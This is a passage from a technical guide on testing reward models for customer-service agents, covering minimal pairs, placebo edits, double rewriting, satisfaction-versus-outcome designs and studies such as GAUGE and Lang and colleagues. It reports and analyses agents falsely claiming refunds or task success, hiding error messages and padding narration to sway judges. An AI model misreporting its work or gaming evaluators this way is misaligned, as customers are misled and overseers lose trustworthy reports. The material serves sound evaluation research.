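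The AppWorld comparison is much weaker evidence about the judges. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was no for every run, because false successes and honest failures are both failures. A perfect judge would have given every run the same verdict with the same confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 measures how well the sequence of calls predicts whether a failed agent will claim success. It can't show that the calls reveal failure, because the data contain no successful runs.

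Advani asks the tau2-bench judges to separate false successes from honest failures. Their AUROCs, between 0.18 and 0.30, show that they took confident messages as evidence of completion. Because both groups had failed, these scores don't show that the judges rank outcomes backwards.

Circularity may affect the 0.83 on tau2-bench. The labeling rule requires every false success to contain a completion phrase, but true successes can have any wording, and some may end with a correct hand-off to a human. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by learning the rule's phrases without learning anything about outcomes. When Advani removed the 30 most influential words and phrases, many of which match the rule, the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. However, that test used the split with shared tasks and left many related phrases in place. Training on everything except the last message is a better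 control, because the rule applies only to that message, and the AUROC was still 0.924. AppWorld avoids the problem because its labels and features share no text, but its results bear on the other question. A cleaner test would compare true and false claims among runs that all end with a completion phrase.

The outcome labels may be a larger problem. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) notes that airline and retail runs pass only if the database is right and the agent told the customer all the required information. A run can therefore get a reward of 0 even if the agent issued the refund, and Advani's rule would count a true statement about the refund as false success. The human check of 200 runs doesn't address this, because the annotators classified how the agent ended the conversation.

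Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 runs that they list under tau2-bench's retail domain, all by the model Kimi K2.6. The experts disagreed with 11 of the benchmark's verdicts. Eight of those, about 7% of all the runs, were successes that the benchmark had marked as failures. In one, the agent gave a customer the correct cost of his remaining flights, $708, but failed because the check required "1628", a total that included flights he was canceling. (The audit files this under retail, although it is an airline task.) Advani's retail agents failed 22% of their runs. If 7% of their runs were also successes marked as failures, nearly a third of those failures would really be successes. One agent on 112 tasks supports only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the 47% could be much too high. The airline figure has a similar weakness,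 because the benchmark's next version, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026).

On tau2-bench, classifiers detected signs of the outcome more reliably when applied to a new model than to a new kind of task. Classifiers trained on seven model families and tested on the eighth averaged 0.91, though they had seen the same tasks in training. Logistic regression fell to 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks or the reverse, and adding 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.83.

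The study is a workshop paper by a single author, and it sometimes gives slightly different figures for the same quantity (the retail share is 47% in one place and 48% in another). The AppWorld agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to current agents. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robot arms, a system using Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its 20 failed attempts, and two systems using Claude Opus models did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs. The rate varies so much between systems and tasks that testers have to measure it on the system they are testing.

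## Building minimal pairs for a reward model

A classifier can show that the text contains evidence of the outcome, but not which words affect the reward model's score. To find out, a tester scores a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. In the refund example, the refund and the sentence about it can vary independently, so the tester must first choose which one to vary.

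### Four pairs from one refund

| Pair | First version | Second version | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | Refund exists, agent claims it | Refund is missing, agent claims it | Does anything besides the intended text reach the model? |
| Same outcome | Refund is missing, agent claims it | Refund is missing, agent admits it | How much does the wording earn when the outcome is fixed? |
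| Truthful report | Refund exists, agent reports it | Refund is missing, agent reports that | Does reported success score above reported failure? |
| Conflict | Agent claims a refund, log shows one | Agent claims a refund, log shows an error | Does evidence against the claim lower the score? |

The same-text pair must give a difference of zero, so it tests only the tester's setup. If the difference is 0.3, the two inputs can't have been identical. Perhaps the export script put a refund status in a header, or cut the two tool results at different points. (Rounding can change the last decimal places when the model processes texts in different batches, but not by 0.3.) This check should come first because a leaked status field would contaminate the other pairs too.

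In the same-outcome pair, neither customer has the money. One agent falsely says it issued a refund, and the other sends the honest transfer message. If these score 1.2 and 0.2, a language model trained on the reward earns 1.0 more for the false claim than for the honest message. The pair therefore measures the incentive to misreport, which may be what the tester wants to know. It can't show how the reward model scores refunds, because neither version includes one.

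When the reports "Your refund has gone through" and "Your refund has not gone through" are true, the outcome changes along with the wording, but the difference in their scores would be the same if they were false. The pair is still a useful basic check, because a model that scores both the same has probably not learned that customers want their refunds.

The conflict pair needs an input that includes tool outputs. The agent's sentence stays the same in both versions, but the refund tool returns "status: succeeded" in one and "error: manual approval required" in the other. If the score barely changes, the model is relying on the agent's claim and making little use of the tool output.

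### Where to put the fact

A tester has to choose where in the text to describe a missing refund, and that choice affects what a score difference can mean. Features such as a poem's metre don't require this choice because they are part of the text itself.

Stating the outcome in the agent's own reply can confound a minimal pair. For example, "I'm sorry, the refund did not go through" combines a missing refund, bad news and a candid agent. Raters may have penalized the missing refund and rewarded the candor. If those effects are −0.8 and +0.8, the score doesn't change, and the tester wrongly concludes that refunds don't affect the model's scores.

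Text that the agent didn't write avoids this problem. The tester could add a log line ("Refund status: void"), a later message from the customer ("I've checked my account and the $245 isn't there") or a note from another team ("Payments team: no refund on file"). Each has a drawback. A reward model trained only on requests and final answers may never have seen a log line, so an unchanged score may only mean that the format is unfamiliar. A customer's disappointment suggests a poor reply for reasons beyond the refund. Internal notes are probably rare in ordinary chat data.

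Notes and customer messages raise another difficulty. They come before the reply that the model scores, so they are part of the prompt, and scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. A reward model may score every reply lower after one note than after another, and training would never correct it. The tester should score two replies after each note and compare the gaps between them, which are called margins. These scores are invented:

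| Note in the prompt | Claim of a refund | Transfer to a colleague | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on file | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No refund on file | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |

The claim's score falls by only 0.3, which could be a general shift between the two prompts. But the margin falls by 1.4, and the transfer now ranks first. For a later customer message, the tester can likewise compare the margin between two possible next replies, one that repeats the claim and one that offers to investigate. But if the model learned from comparisons of whole trajectories, a log line inside a trajectory is part of the response, so the tester can compare scores directly.

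It is best to try several placements and report each one separately, because an average would hide differences between them. If the score falls whether the missing refund appears in a log line, a note or a customer message, the missing refund is a more likely cause than any one format. If only the agent's own admission changes the score, the model is probably responding to candor or bad news.

### Keeping the rest of the text the same

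The two versions should match in length and tone. "Refund status: paid" and "Refund status: void" differ in only one word. "Your refund is on its way!" and "Unfortunately, after checking our records, I was unable to locate a refund" differ in length, warmth and formality as well as in what they report about the refund.

Testers who need thousands of pairs usually have a language model write them, and language models change more than they are told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to make responses more positive or more negative and to change nothing else. One response was a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit". In the positive version, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of what the Task Rabbit service does. The reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, and a tester who hadn't read the two texts would have attributed the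 rise to positive sentiment. Some responses have no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

People should therefore read at least a sample of the pairs. They should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which feature the tester meant to change, and list every difference they notice. If they mention anything besides the refund, the pair needs another edit.

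Automatic checks are weaker. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit responses with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules strip headings and bullet points, shorten redundant text, neutralize confident or flattering phrases, and delete repetition. An edited version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code. Mathematics and code edits must also keep every number. These checks catch clumsy edits but not small reversals of meaning. For example, "The refunds table has no entry for this customer" shares eight of its nine words with "The refunds table has an entry for this customer."

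The rules are more useful to a refund tester as a source of placebo edits, which change a similar amount of text without changing anything that should matter. A placebo can also copy the form of the real edit. If the test line is "The refunds table has no entry for this customer", the placebo could be "The newsletter table has no entry for this customer". If the placebo scores 0.5 lower than a line that reports a newsletter entry, then about 0.5 of any drop from the refund line probably comes from the words "no entry" rather than from the missing refund.

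In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) place two answers to one question under an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally, because both are now irrelevant. A tester can use the same idea as another control by placing the two refund lines in a conversation about a pancake recipe. Most of the score difference should disappear. If it doesn't, the model is probably responding to words such as "void" or "error" wherever they occur.

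The tester should also write the fact in several ways, since any one wording has associations of its own, and should edit in both directions, removing the refund from some conversations that report one and adding it to others that don't. The two effects can differ a lot. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the question was why cattle can fly and the behavior under test was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." to the start of a poor answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, while removing the direct opening from a good answer lowered its score only from 7.1 to 5.8. The poor answer had described cattle as having wings, so the new sentence supplied a clear, correct answer as well as a direct one. The good answer still reached the right conclusion in its second sentence after the edit. The larger effect therefore probably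 includes some credit for correctness.

### Rewriting twice

In 2024, Reber and colleagues proposed a correction for the side effects of language-model rewrites. GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, whatever feature it is told to change. If a tester compares an original with its rewrite, the difference in score includes the effect of this cleanup. The correction is to have the language model rewrite its own rewrite, restoring the chosen feature to its original state, and then compare the two rewrites, since both have had the cleanup.

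Let y be a response that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that removes it, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) a second rewrite that restores it. The estimated effect of the feature for this response is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

If a response starts without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The tester again subtracts the score without the feature from the score with it. Averaging these differences separately for responses that started with the feature and those that started without it gives one effect for each direction of edit.

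To test the method, the researchers needed a feature with no real effect on the score. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

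In real reward models, a simple comparison of long and short responses showed much larger effects of length than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from other differences between long and short responses in the test data.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased needs two conditions. The side changes must follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition, but apologies don't. A language model that turns a successful refund message into a failed one will probably add "I'm sorry", then delete it when it turns the message back. Only one of the two rewrites then contains the apology, so comparing them includes the apology's effect. The method is meant for large collections, where it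 is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews in both steps cost about $60. A tester who changes one word of a log line by hand doesn't need it.

### From scores to an estimate

The simplest measure is the score difference between the two versions of one response. A second measure, needed when the edit is in the prompt, is the change in margin between the edited response and a fixed alternative. The third is the share of preferences flipped, meaning comparisons in which the edit reverses the model's ranking. This share is easy to understand, but it depends on how close the comparisons were to begin with, since a trivial edit reverses a margin of 0.1 while a serious one may not reverse a margin of 5.

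Liu and colleagues use the change in margin and the flip together. For a chosen response y⁺, its edited version y′ and a rejected response y⁻, they compute

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and m′ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y⁻),

then record |m − m′| and whether m′ is below zero. This suits their purpose, which is to find comparisons that depend on surface style. A refund tester should change two details. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so random rises and falls produce a positive average even when the edit has no consistent effect. The flip indicator also counts comparisons that the model ranked wrongly before the edit. The tester should keep the sign and count flips only where the ranking changed.

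In the following invented example, the tester adds one log line to the trajectory and leaves the agent's sentence about the $245 unchanged. The tester words the line six ways, each with one version for a recorded refund and one for a missing refund. Each wording also has a placebo pair of the same form about the company's newsletter. The placebo difference is the score with the favorable newsletter line minus the score with the unfavorable one.

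| Log line (recorded / missing) | Score, recorded | Score, missing | Difference | Placebo difference | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds table: entry found / no entry | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Refund status: paid / void | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Refund search: 1 result / 0 results | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Refund tool: success / error | 1.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
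| Refund queue: empty / 1 pending | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Refund transfer: confirmed / rejected | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.28 | −0.12 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Without the placebo, the tester would have reported an effect of 1.4. The form of the lines accounts for 0.4 of this, with the word "error" contributing the most. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the remaining 1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the version with the recorded refund.

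The net effects have a standard deviation s of 0.65 over n = 6 wordings. A 95% interval for their mean is

mean ± t × s/√n = 1.00 ± 2.57 × 0.65/√6,

or about 0.3 to 1.7, where 2.57 is the value of Student's t for six observations. The interval is wide because the model hardly responds to two of the wordings. It may not connect an empty refund queue with a paid refund, which a tester who had tried only the first wording would never have discovered. The interval is also approximate, since the tester chose the wordings and didn't draw them at random from real logs.

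A serious test would use each wording in perhaps 100 conversations. The tester would then average the net effects within each wording before computing the interval. Treating all 600 results as independent would make the interval far too narrow, because there are only six wordings.

He and colleagues instead compute their intervals over response pairs, using a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw 300 pairs, with replacement, from the 300 they tested and recompute the result each time. The intervals indicate how much the result might change with other response pairs, but not with other ways of writing the same edit.

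### What recent studies edit

Recent studies apply edited pairs on a much larger scale, but always to features that are visible in the text.

| Study | What the edit changes | Which response it changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | One quality, such as factuality | The better answer gets worse, or the worse answer gets better | Extra training data |
| Liu and colleagues | Formatting, length, tone or verbosity | The chosen response | Weights for the training data |
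| He and colleagues | One behavior that may explain the scores | The lower-scored response gains it, and the higher-scored response loses it | Explanations of the scores |

Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five qualities that matter in an answer, then to improve rejected answers and worsen chosen ones, one quality at a time. They also placed pairs of answers under unrelated questions and trained the reward model to score both answers equally. They kept the examples on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original set of 60,000 comparisons.

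With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the pairwise model, which reads both answers together, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM. The gain over RRM was smaller for a model that scores each answer separately (85.5% against 83.5%), and that model did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

They also tested their models on reWordBench, a set of edits meant to preserve the meaning of RewardBench's examples, which they rebuilt because its creators hadn't released it. One of the edits adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program. The program runs as before, so any fall in its score must come from the comments. Across all the edits, the pairwise model was 72.7% accurate, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training.

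These results show that the edited pairs are good training data, but not that each edit changes a single quality. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other features can change too, as when a clearer answer is also longer. Factuality is the closest of their features to an outcome, but even a factuality edit changes only what the answer states, not the facts themselves.

Liu and colleagues make the opposite kind of edit, one that should not change the score. During training, their method combines the change in margin and the flips into a sensitivity s for each comparison, then multiplies that comparison's loss by 1 − s or 0.1, whichever is larger. On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

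When they measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below its accuracy with ordinary training. A comparison that depends on style early in training may not depend on it later. A minimal-pair result therefore applies to one version of a reward model, and testers should repeat the test after retraining. The researchers also note that their edits sometimes remove useful information, and that they never edit the rejected response.

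The study by He and colleagues comes closest to a test that a refund tester could copy. They train a language model to read two responses and name behaviors that might explain why one scored higher, such as a step-by-step solution. A second language model finds the words that show the behavior, then adds the behavior to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

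For the reward model FsfairX, proposals from the paper's best explainer passed the adding test 65.3% of the time, the removing test 58.6% and both tests 48.4%. GPT-4o's explanations passed both 35.6% of the time. More than half of even the best explainer's plausible explanations therefore failed at least one test, which is a good reason to test edits in both directions.

The tests count only whether a score moved in the expected direction, so a small accidental change can pass. The quality of the edits is also uncertain. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini rated the additions 9.6 and the removals 9.3, but it had written them itself. GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings (9.5 and 9.2). One edit was supposed to add a clarifying question about waves but also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon, and the score rose by 2.5. Removing a similar clarifying invitation from the better answer lowered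 the score by only 0.3.

All these methods start from a feature that a person or language model has already named. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures without naming a feature. A language model trained to write good responses proposes likely next words, and the search picks those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score. It differs from an ordinary good response in many ways, so it shows that the reward model has a fault but not what causes it. A tester can then build minimal pairs from it by changing back one feature at a time until the score recovers.

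## What a minimal-pair result shows and what it does not

In the invented test of six log lines, a recorded refund scored 1.0 higher on average than a missing one, after the tester had subtracted the placebo. A tester could draw several conclusions from this. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The reward model reacts to the statement about the refund.
2. It reacts in the right direction and by about the right amount.
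3. It values the stated refund apart from the customer's satisfaction.
4. Its score follows the refund when nobody states whether one exists.
5. A system trained on the score would try to get real refunds issued.

"Values" here means only that stating the fact in the text raises the score when everything else stays the same. Minimal pairs can support the list up to the conclusion about satisfaction. They can't show that the score depends on whether an unstated refund happened, because identical texts that don't mention the refund always get the same score. They also can't show what training would produce, because the tester wrote the texts rather than a trained system.

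The six log lines support the claim that the model reacts to the statement, since the interval around the effect excludes zero. The effect is also in the expected direction.

The size of the score difference is harder to judge because scores have no natural unit. One option is to show the same pairs to raters. If 95% of them prefer the version with the recorded refund, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the model's gap of 1.0 is only about a third of that. Another option is to measure a second feature for comparison. If adding an apology raises the score by 1.2, an agent that apologizes without making the refund scores 0.2 higher than one that makes the refund without apologizing. Few developers would want that ranking, even though both effects have the right sign.

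### Separating benefit from satisfaction

A customer who gets a refund is usually pleased, and raters tend to like conversations with pleased customers. If one version of a pair has a refund and a pleased customer, and the other has no refund and an angry customer, we can't tell from the difference in score which change the model responded to.

The remedy is to vary the two features separately, which takes four versions of the conversation. The customer's last message is either "Thanks, you've been wonderful" or "This took far too long", and the last log line is either "Refund transfer: confirmed" or "Refund transfer: rejected". The thank-you message mustn't mention the money, since "I can see the $245" would state the refund a second time. (If the reward model treats the customer's message as part of the prompt, the tester should compare margins instead of scores.) These scores are invented:

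| | Need met | Need unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfied | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Customer dissatisfied | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The tester gets the effect of each feature by averaging over the two values of the other:

effect of satisfaction = [(2.0 − 0.5) + (1.6 − 0.1)] / 2 = 1.5

effect of the met need = [(2.0 − 1.6) + (0.5 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.4

interaction = (2.0 − 1.6) − (0.5 − 0.1) = 0

The interaction measures whether the refund matters more when the customer is satisfied. Here it matters equally either way.

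These results suggest that the stated refund raises the score independently of the customer's satisfaction, but satisfaction raises it almost four times as much. The conversation with a pleased customer and no refund scores 1.1 higher than the one with an annoyed customer and a refund, so the model predicts that 75% of raters would prefer the one without the refund. A tester who compared only the two extreme versions would have found a gap of 1.9 and might have attributed all of it to the refund, even though 1.5 of it came from the customer's mood.

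Other patterns are possible, and each suggests a different fault or none:

| Satisfied, met | Satisfied, unmet | Dissatisfied, met | Dissatisfied, unmet | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Both features count, independently |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only satisfaction counts |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Only the met need counts |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | The customer's thanks override the log |
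| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The customer's complaint overrides the log |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | A met need lowers the score |

For anyone concerned with false success, the most worrying pattern is that a rejected transfer in the log doesn't affect the score when the customer says thanks. A false claim of a refund tends to produce this case, with a customer who is grateful but hasn't been paid. If the score falls when the customer's need is met, the tester should first look for a mistake in the pairs, then check whether the scenarios include refunds that company policy forbids.

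If the score changes with the customer's satisfaction but not with the log line about the refund, the model may give the refund no weight or may fail to process the log line. The tester can check by removing the customer's last message. If changing the log line then changes the score, the model can process it, but the customer's satisfaction outweighs it when the message is present.

A satisfaction effect isn't a fault in itself, since people value courteous service. The developers, or raters who know both the outcome and the customer's mood, should decide how large it should be. The interaction also needs more data than the other two numbers. If the four scores have equal and independent random errors, its standard error is twice theirs, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many scenarios.

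### Satisfied customers with failed tasks

*GAUGE*, which three Amazon researchers published in September 2026, shows how often satisfaction and success do not match in ordinary simulated conversations. Language models played customers on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, and the benchmark's own check decided whether each task succeeded. The main comparison covered about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents built on models from six providers.

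Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated a sample of 150 conversations on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample included agents that the researchers had deliberately crippled, for example by limiting the number of steps, so its failure rate of 57.3% is higher than normal. Counting a rating of 5 or more as satisfied gives the following table, in which the second row comes from subtracting the reported numbers from the total:

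| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |

Rater satisfaction did not help predict whether the task had succeeded. Only forty conversations had satisfied raters, so the true failure rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. But across the full range of satisfaction ratings, the AUROC was 0.44 (rough 95% interval 0.35 to 0.53), so satisfaction was at best a very weak sign of success in this sample. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did no better.

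One of the crippled agents, which had to stop after six steps, completed none of its tasks but averaged 4.64 for satisfaction. The same model with its standard settings completed 67% and averaged 4.15. Each average covers only a small part of the 150 conversations. The paper's explanation is that the crippled agent seemed helpful in every turn until the conversation broke off.

The researchers also had language models rate the conversations in two roles. As a shopper, the model was given only the customer's and agent's messages, and rated how the conversation felt. As an operations supervisor, it was also given the tool calls and the customer's goal, and rated whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. Across the 25 agents, the failure rate was 40.2% for all conversations, 32.7% for those the shopper rated satisfactory, and 20.0% for those the supervisor accepted. The AUROC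 was 0.49 for the shopper and 0.73 for the supervisor. Access to the tool calls probably explains much of the difference, but the two roles also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that access.

Average satisfaction distinguished some good agents from bad ones, but not all. Mistral-Small completed 28% of its tasks and received an average rating of 3.99 from the shopper, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84% and received 5.97. But one configuration of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 received nearly the same average ratings, 5.60 and 5.62, although Qwen completed 37% of its tasks and DeepSeek completed 78%. The customer's personality also affected the ratings. In a separate set of runs, the agents were equally successful with anxious and skeptical customers, but the shopper's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

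GAUGE didn't vary the stated outcome and the stated mood separately, so it can't show how a trained reward model would weigh them. Some of its failures may also be mislabeled, because Vaghasiya and colleagues found successes among tau2-bench's recorded failures. But GAUGE does give a good reason to test every combination of outcome and mood, because a reward model trained on ratings like the panel's would have had little chance to learn to distinguish whether a customer got a refund from whether the customer seemed content.

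Evaluators that see more of the evidence can still give too much weight to an agent's narration. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only the narration, while keeping the agent's actions and screens fixed, raised judges' false positive rate.

### Two readings of a good result

Minimal-pair tests don't show whether the score tracks refunds that the text doesn't mention. This is true even of the best possible result, where the stated refund has a large effect in every wording, satisfaction has a modest effect, and the two don't interact. One reward model might respond strongly to the log line but have an AUROC of 0.5 on conversations without one, while another hardly responds to the log line but reaches 0.7 on those conversations by using subtle signs in the agent's wording. Testing for this requires natural conversations whose outcomes someone has looked up.

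On one reading, the result is still evidence that the model has learned a real part of human values. Someone who wants customers to get their money back can be fooled by a forged receipt, but the mistake is then about the facts. By the same reasoning, a reward model only needs to rank stated outcomes correctly, and developers can establish what happened by other means, such as adding the result of a database query to the text. The query can't settle whether a prompt refund matters more than the privacy of another customer whose account the agent opened by mistake. A reward model has to make that kind of judgment, and minimal pairs test it directly. They are especially informative when the model fails, because better fact-finding won't fix a model that gives the same score whether the text says the refund was issued or missing.

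The more skeptical reading is that a reward model that does well on written scenarios may still fail on unfamiliar cases or under optimization. A model that predicts raters' choices and one that weighs the outcomes themselves would score clear, truthful scenarios almost identically. They would differ where the text could mislead a rater, for example when a rejected transfer comes with an official-looking but irrelevant reference number. Ordinary minimal pairs include few such cases because testers try to make the stated fact as clear as possible.

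Optimization makes rare errors matter more. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets an undeserved high score. A test on 100 random responses has a 90% chance of missing every such error (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A training run that samples 200,000 responses will include about 200 of them, and each high score makes similar responses more likely. In the earlier example of the itch-scratching robot, the reward model ranked unseen attempts well, but the robot almost always failed.

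The two readings disagree mainly about how well the test scenarios represent the texts that the model will score later. The tester can get some evidence by writing scenarios unlike anything in the training data, such as the agent issuing the refund twice, sending the right amount in the wrong currency, or paying it to a card held by the customer's former spouse. If the model's rankings still agree with those of well-informed people, the favorable reading becomes more plausible. The favorable reading seems reasonable for a reward model that will rank finished trajectories of a familiar kind, with the record included. The skeptical reading should carry more weight for a model whose scores will guide thousands of training steps, because training changes the texts that the model scores.

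### How training can make a result out of date

The text-only reward model from earlier, trained when 80% of refund claims were true, gave the claim a score of 0.6. Suppose an honest report of failure is worth 0 and also scores 0. The agent handles 1,000 requests, and a refund exists in 300 of them. Before training, the agent claims a refund exists in all 300 of those cases and in 75 others where it doesn't, so 80% of its 375 claims are true. It reports failure in the remaining 625 cases.

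At this point the reward is accurate on average. The total reward for the claims is 375 × 0.6 = 225, and their true value is 300 − 75 = 225.

Claiming a refund always scores 0.6 more than admitting failure, so training pushes the agent to claim one every time. If it learns to do this without issuing any more refunds, only 30% of its claims are true:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
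| True claims | 300 | 300 |
| False claims | 75 | 700 |
| Score per claim | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True average per claim | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total reward | 225 | 600 |
| Total true value | 225 | −400 |

The reward has more than doubled, while 625 more customers believe in refunds that don't exist.

If a share p of the claims is true, the average claim is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This exceeds the honest report's 0 only if more than half of the claims are true. When fewer are true, the reward model still gives the claim a score of 0.6 because the words haven't changed.

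Signs in the text can become unreliable in the same way. The better reward model from earlier gave 0.9 to claims with the words "to your original payment method", and those claims were usually true. An agent that learns to add the phrase to every claim gets 0.9 each time, although the phrase is no longer evidence about the refund. The better model's scores are now too high by 1.3 per claim, compared with 1.0 for the simpler model.

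An agent might also learn to issue more real refunds, but this reward does not encourage this. The claim scores 0.6 whether or not the agent issues the refund, and calling the refund tool takes extra steps and may return an error. Developers can limit the damage by training for fewer steps or penalizing the agent for moving too far from its original behavior, but neither measure makes the false claim score lower than the honest report.

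The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout this example, so the original minimal pairs would give the same results after training as before. But the tester's estimate of how well scores match outcomes is no longer valid, because it depended on how often the old agent described outcomes accurately. The trained agent may also write in ways that the original pairs didn't cover.

### Optimizing for how good things look

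Lang and colleagues use their model of raters who see only part of each run to prove which agent scores highest in this kind of training. They assume that the same events always look the same to the raters, and that developers collect unlimited comparisons but treat the raters as having seen everything. Under these assumptions, the highest-scoring agent is the one whose runs have the highest average value as the raters estimate it from what they see and believe, rather than the highest average true value.

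Lang and colleagues divide the raters' errors into two parts:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

With O and U as the averages of these errors over the agent's runs,

J_obs = J + O − U.

An agent that only looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is truly best, so its O − U must be higher. That requires higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. The theorem therefore guarantees at least one of two failures whenever neither agent is best on both measures.

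The first failure is deceptive inflation, in which the agent raises J_obs while the raters overestimate it more than they would the best agent. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. The refund claims are an example. To the raters from earlier, who read only the messages, every refund claim looks worth 0.9. The best agent claims the 300 real refunds and admits the 700 failures:

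| Average per request | Best agent | Agent that always claims a refund |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Apparent value, J_obs | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Overestimation, O | 0 | 1.33 |
| Underestimation, U | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The raters slightly underestimate the honest agent because they never fully believe its claims. When every outcome is worth 1 or 0 and the raters are always certain, O is the share of runs that are false positives.

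The second failure is overjustification, in which the agent does less good than the best agent but raters are less likely to underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A refund agent could do the same if the raters were too suspicious. Suppose they think a bare claim of a refund is true only 40% of the time, so it looks worth −0.2. The agent can convince them by pasting the customer's entire account history into the reply, but the clutter makes the reply worth 0.3 less to the customer. Training then favors a real refund with the history, which is worth 0.7 and looks worth 0.7, over a real refund with a bare claim, which is worth 1 but looks worth −0.2.

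Making raters more skeptical can therefore replace one failure with the other. In the earlier software example, the agent does best by hiding error messages if raters seldom suspect that an empty log hides errors. In another example, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can choose to produce a long log, which raters dislike. If raters suspect that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent does best by producing the long log. Small experiments with simulated raters matched the predicted switching points exactly in the first example and in all but four cases in the second.

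The theorem doesn't establish how large either failure will be, and real training rarely finds the best possible agent. Its model of raters is also simpler than real people, though Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the problem remains if the people making the comparisons couldn't see the refund.

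### Testing the trained system

Since training changes the texts, the tester should repeat the measurements on the trained system:

1. Draw fresh responses from the current system, on tasks that it didn't see in training, and check each outcome independently.
2. Calculate the share of claims that are true, and compare it with the share when the developers fitted the reward model.
3. Recalculate the AUROC of the reward model's scores.
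4. Build new minimal pairs from the system's new wordings, including the test that separates benefit from satisfaction.

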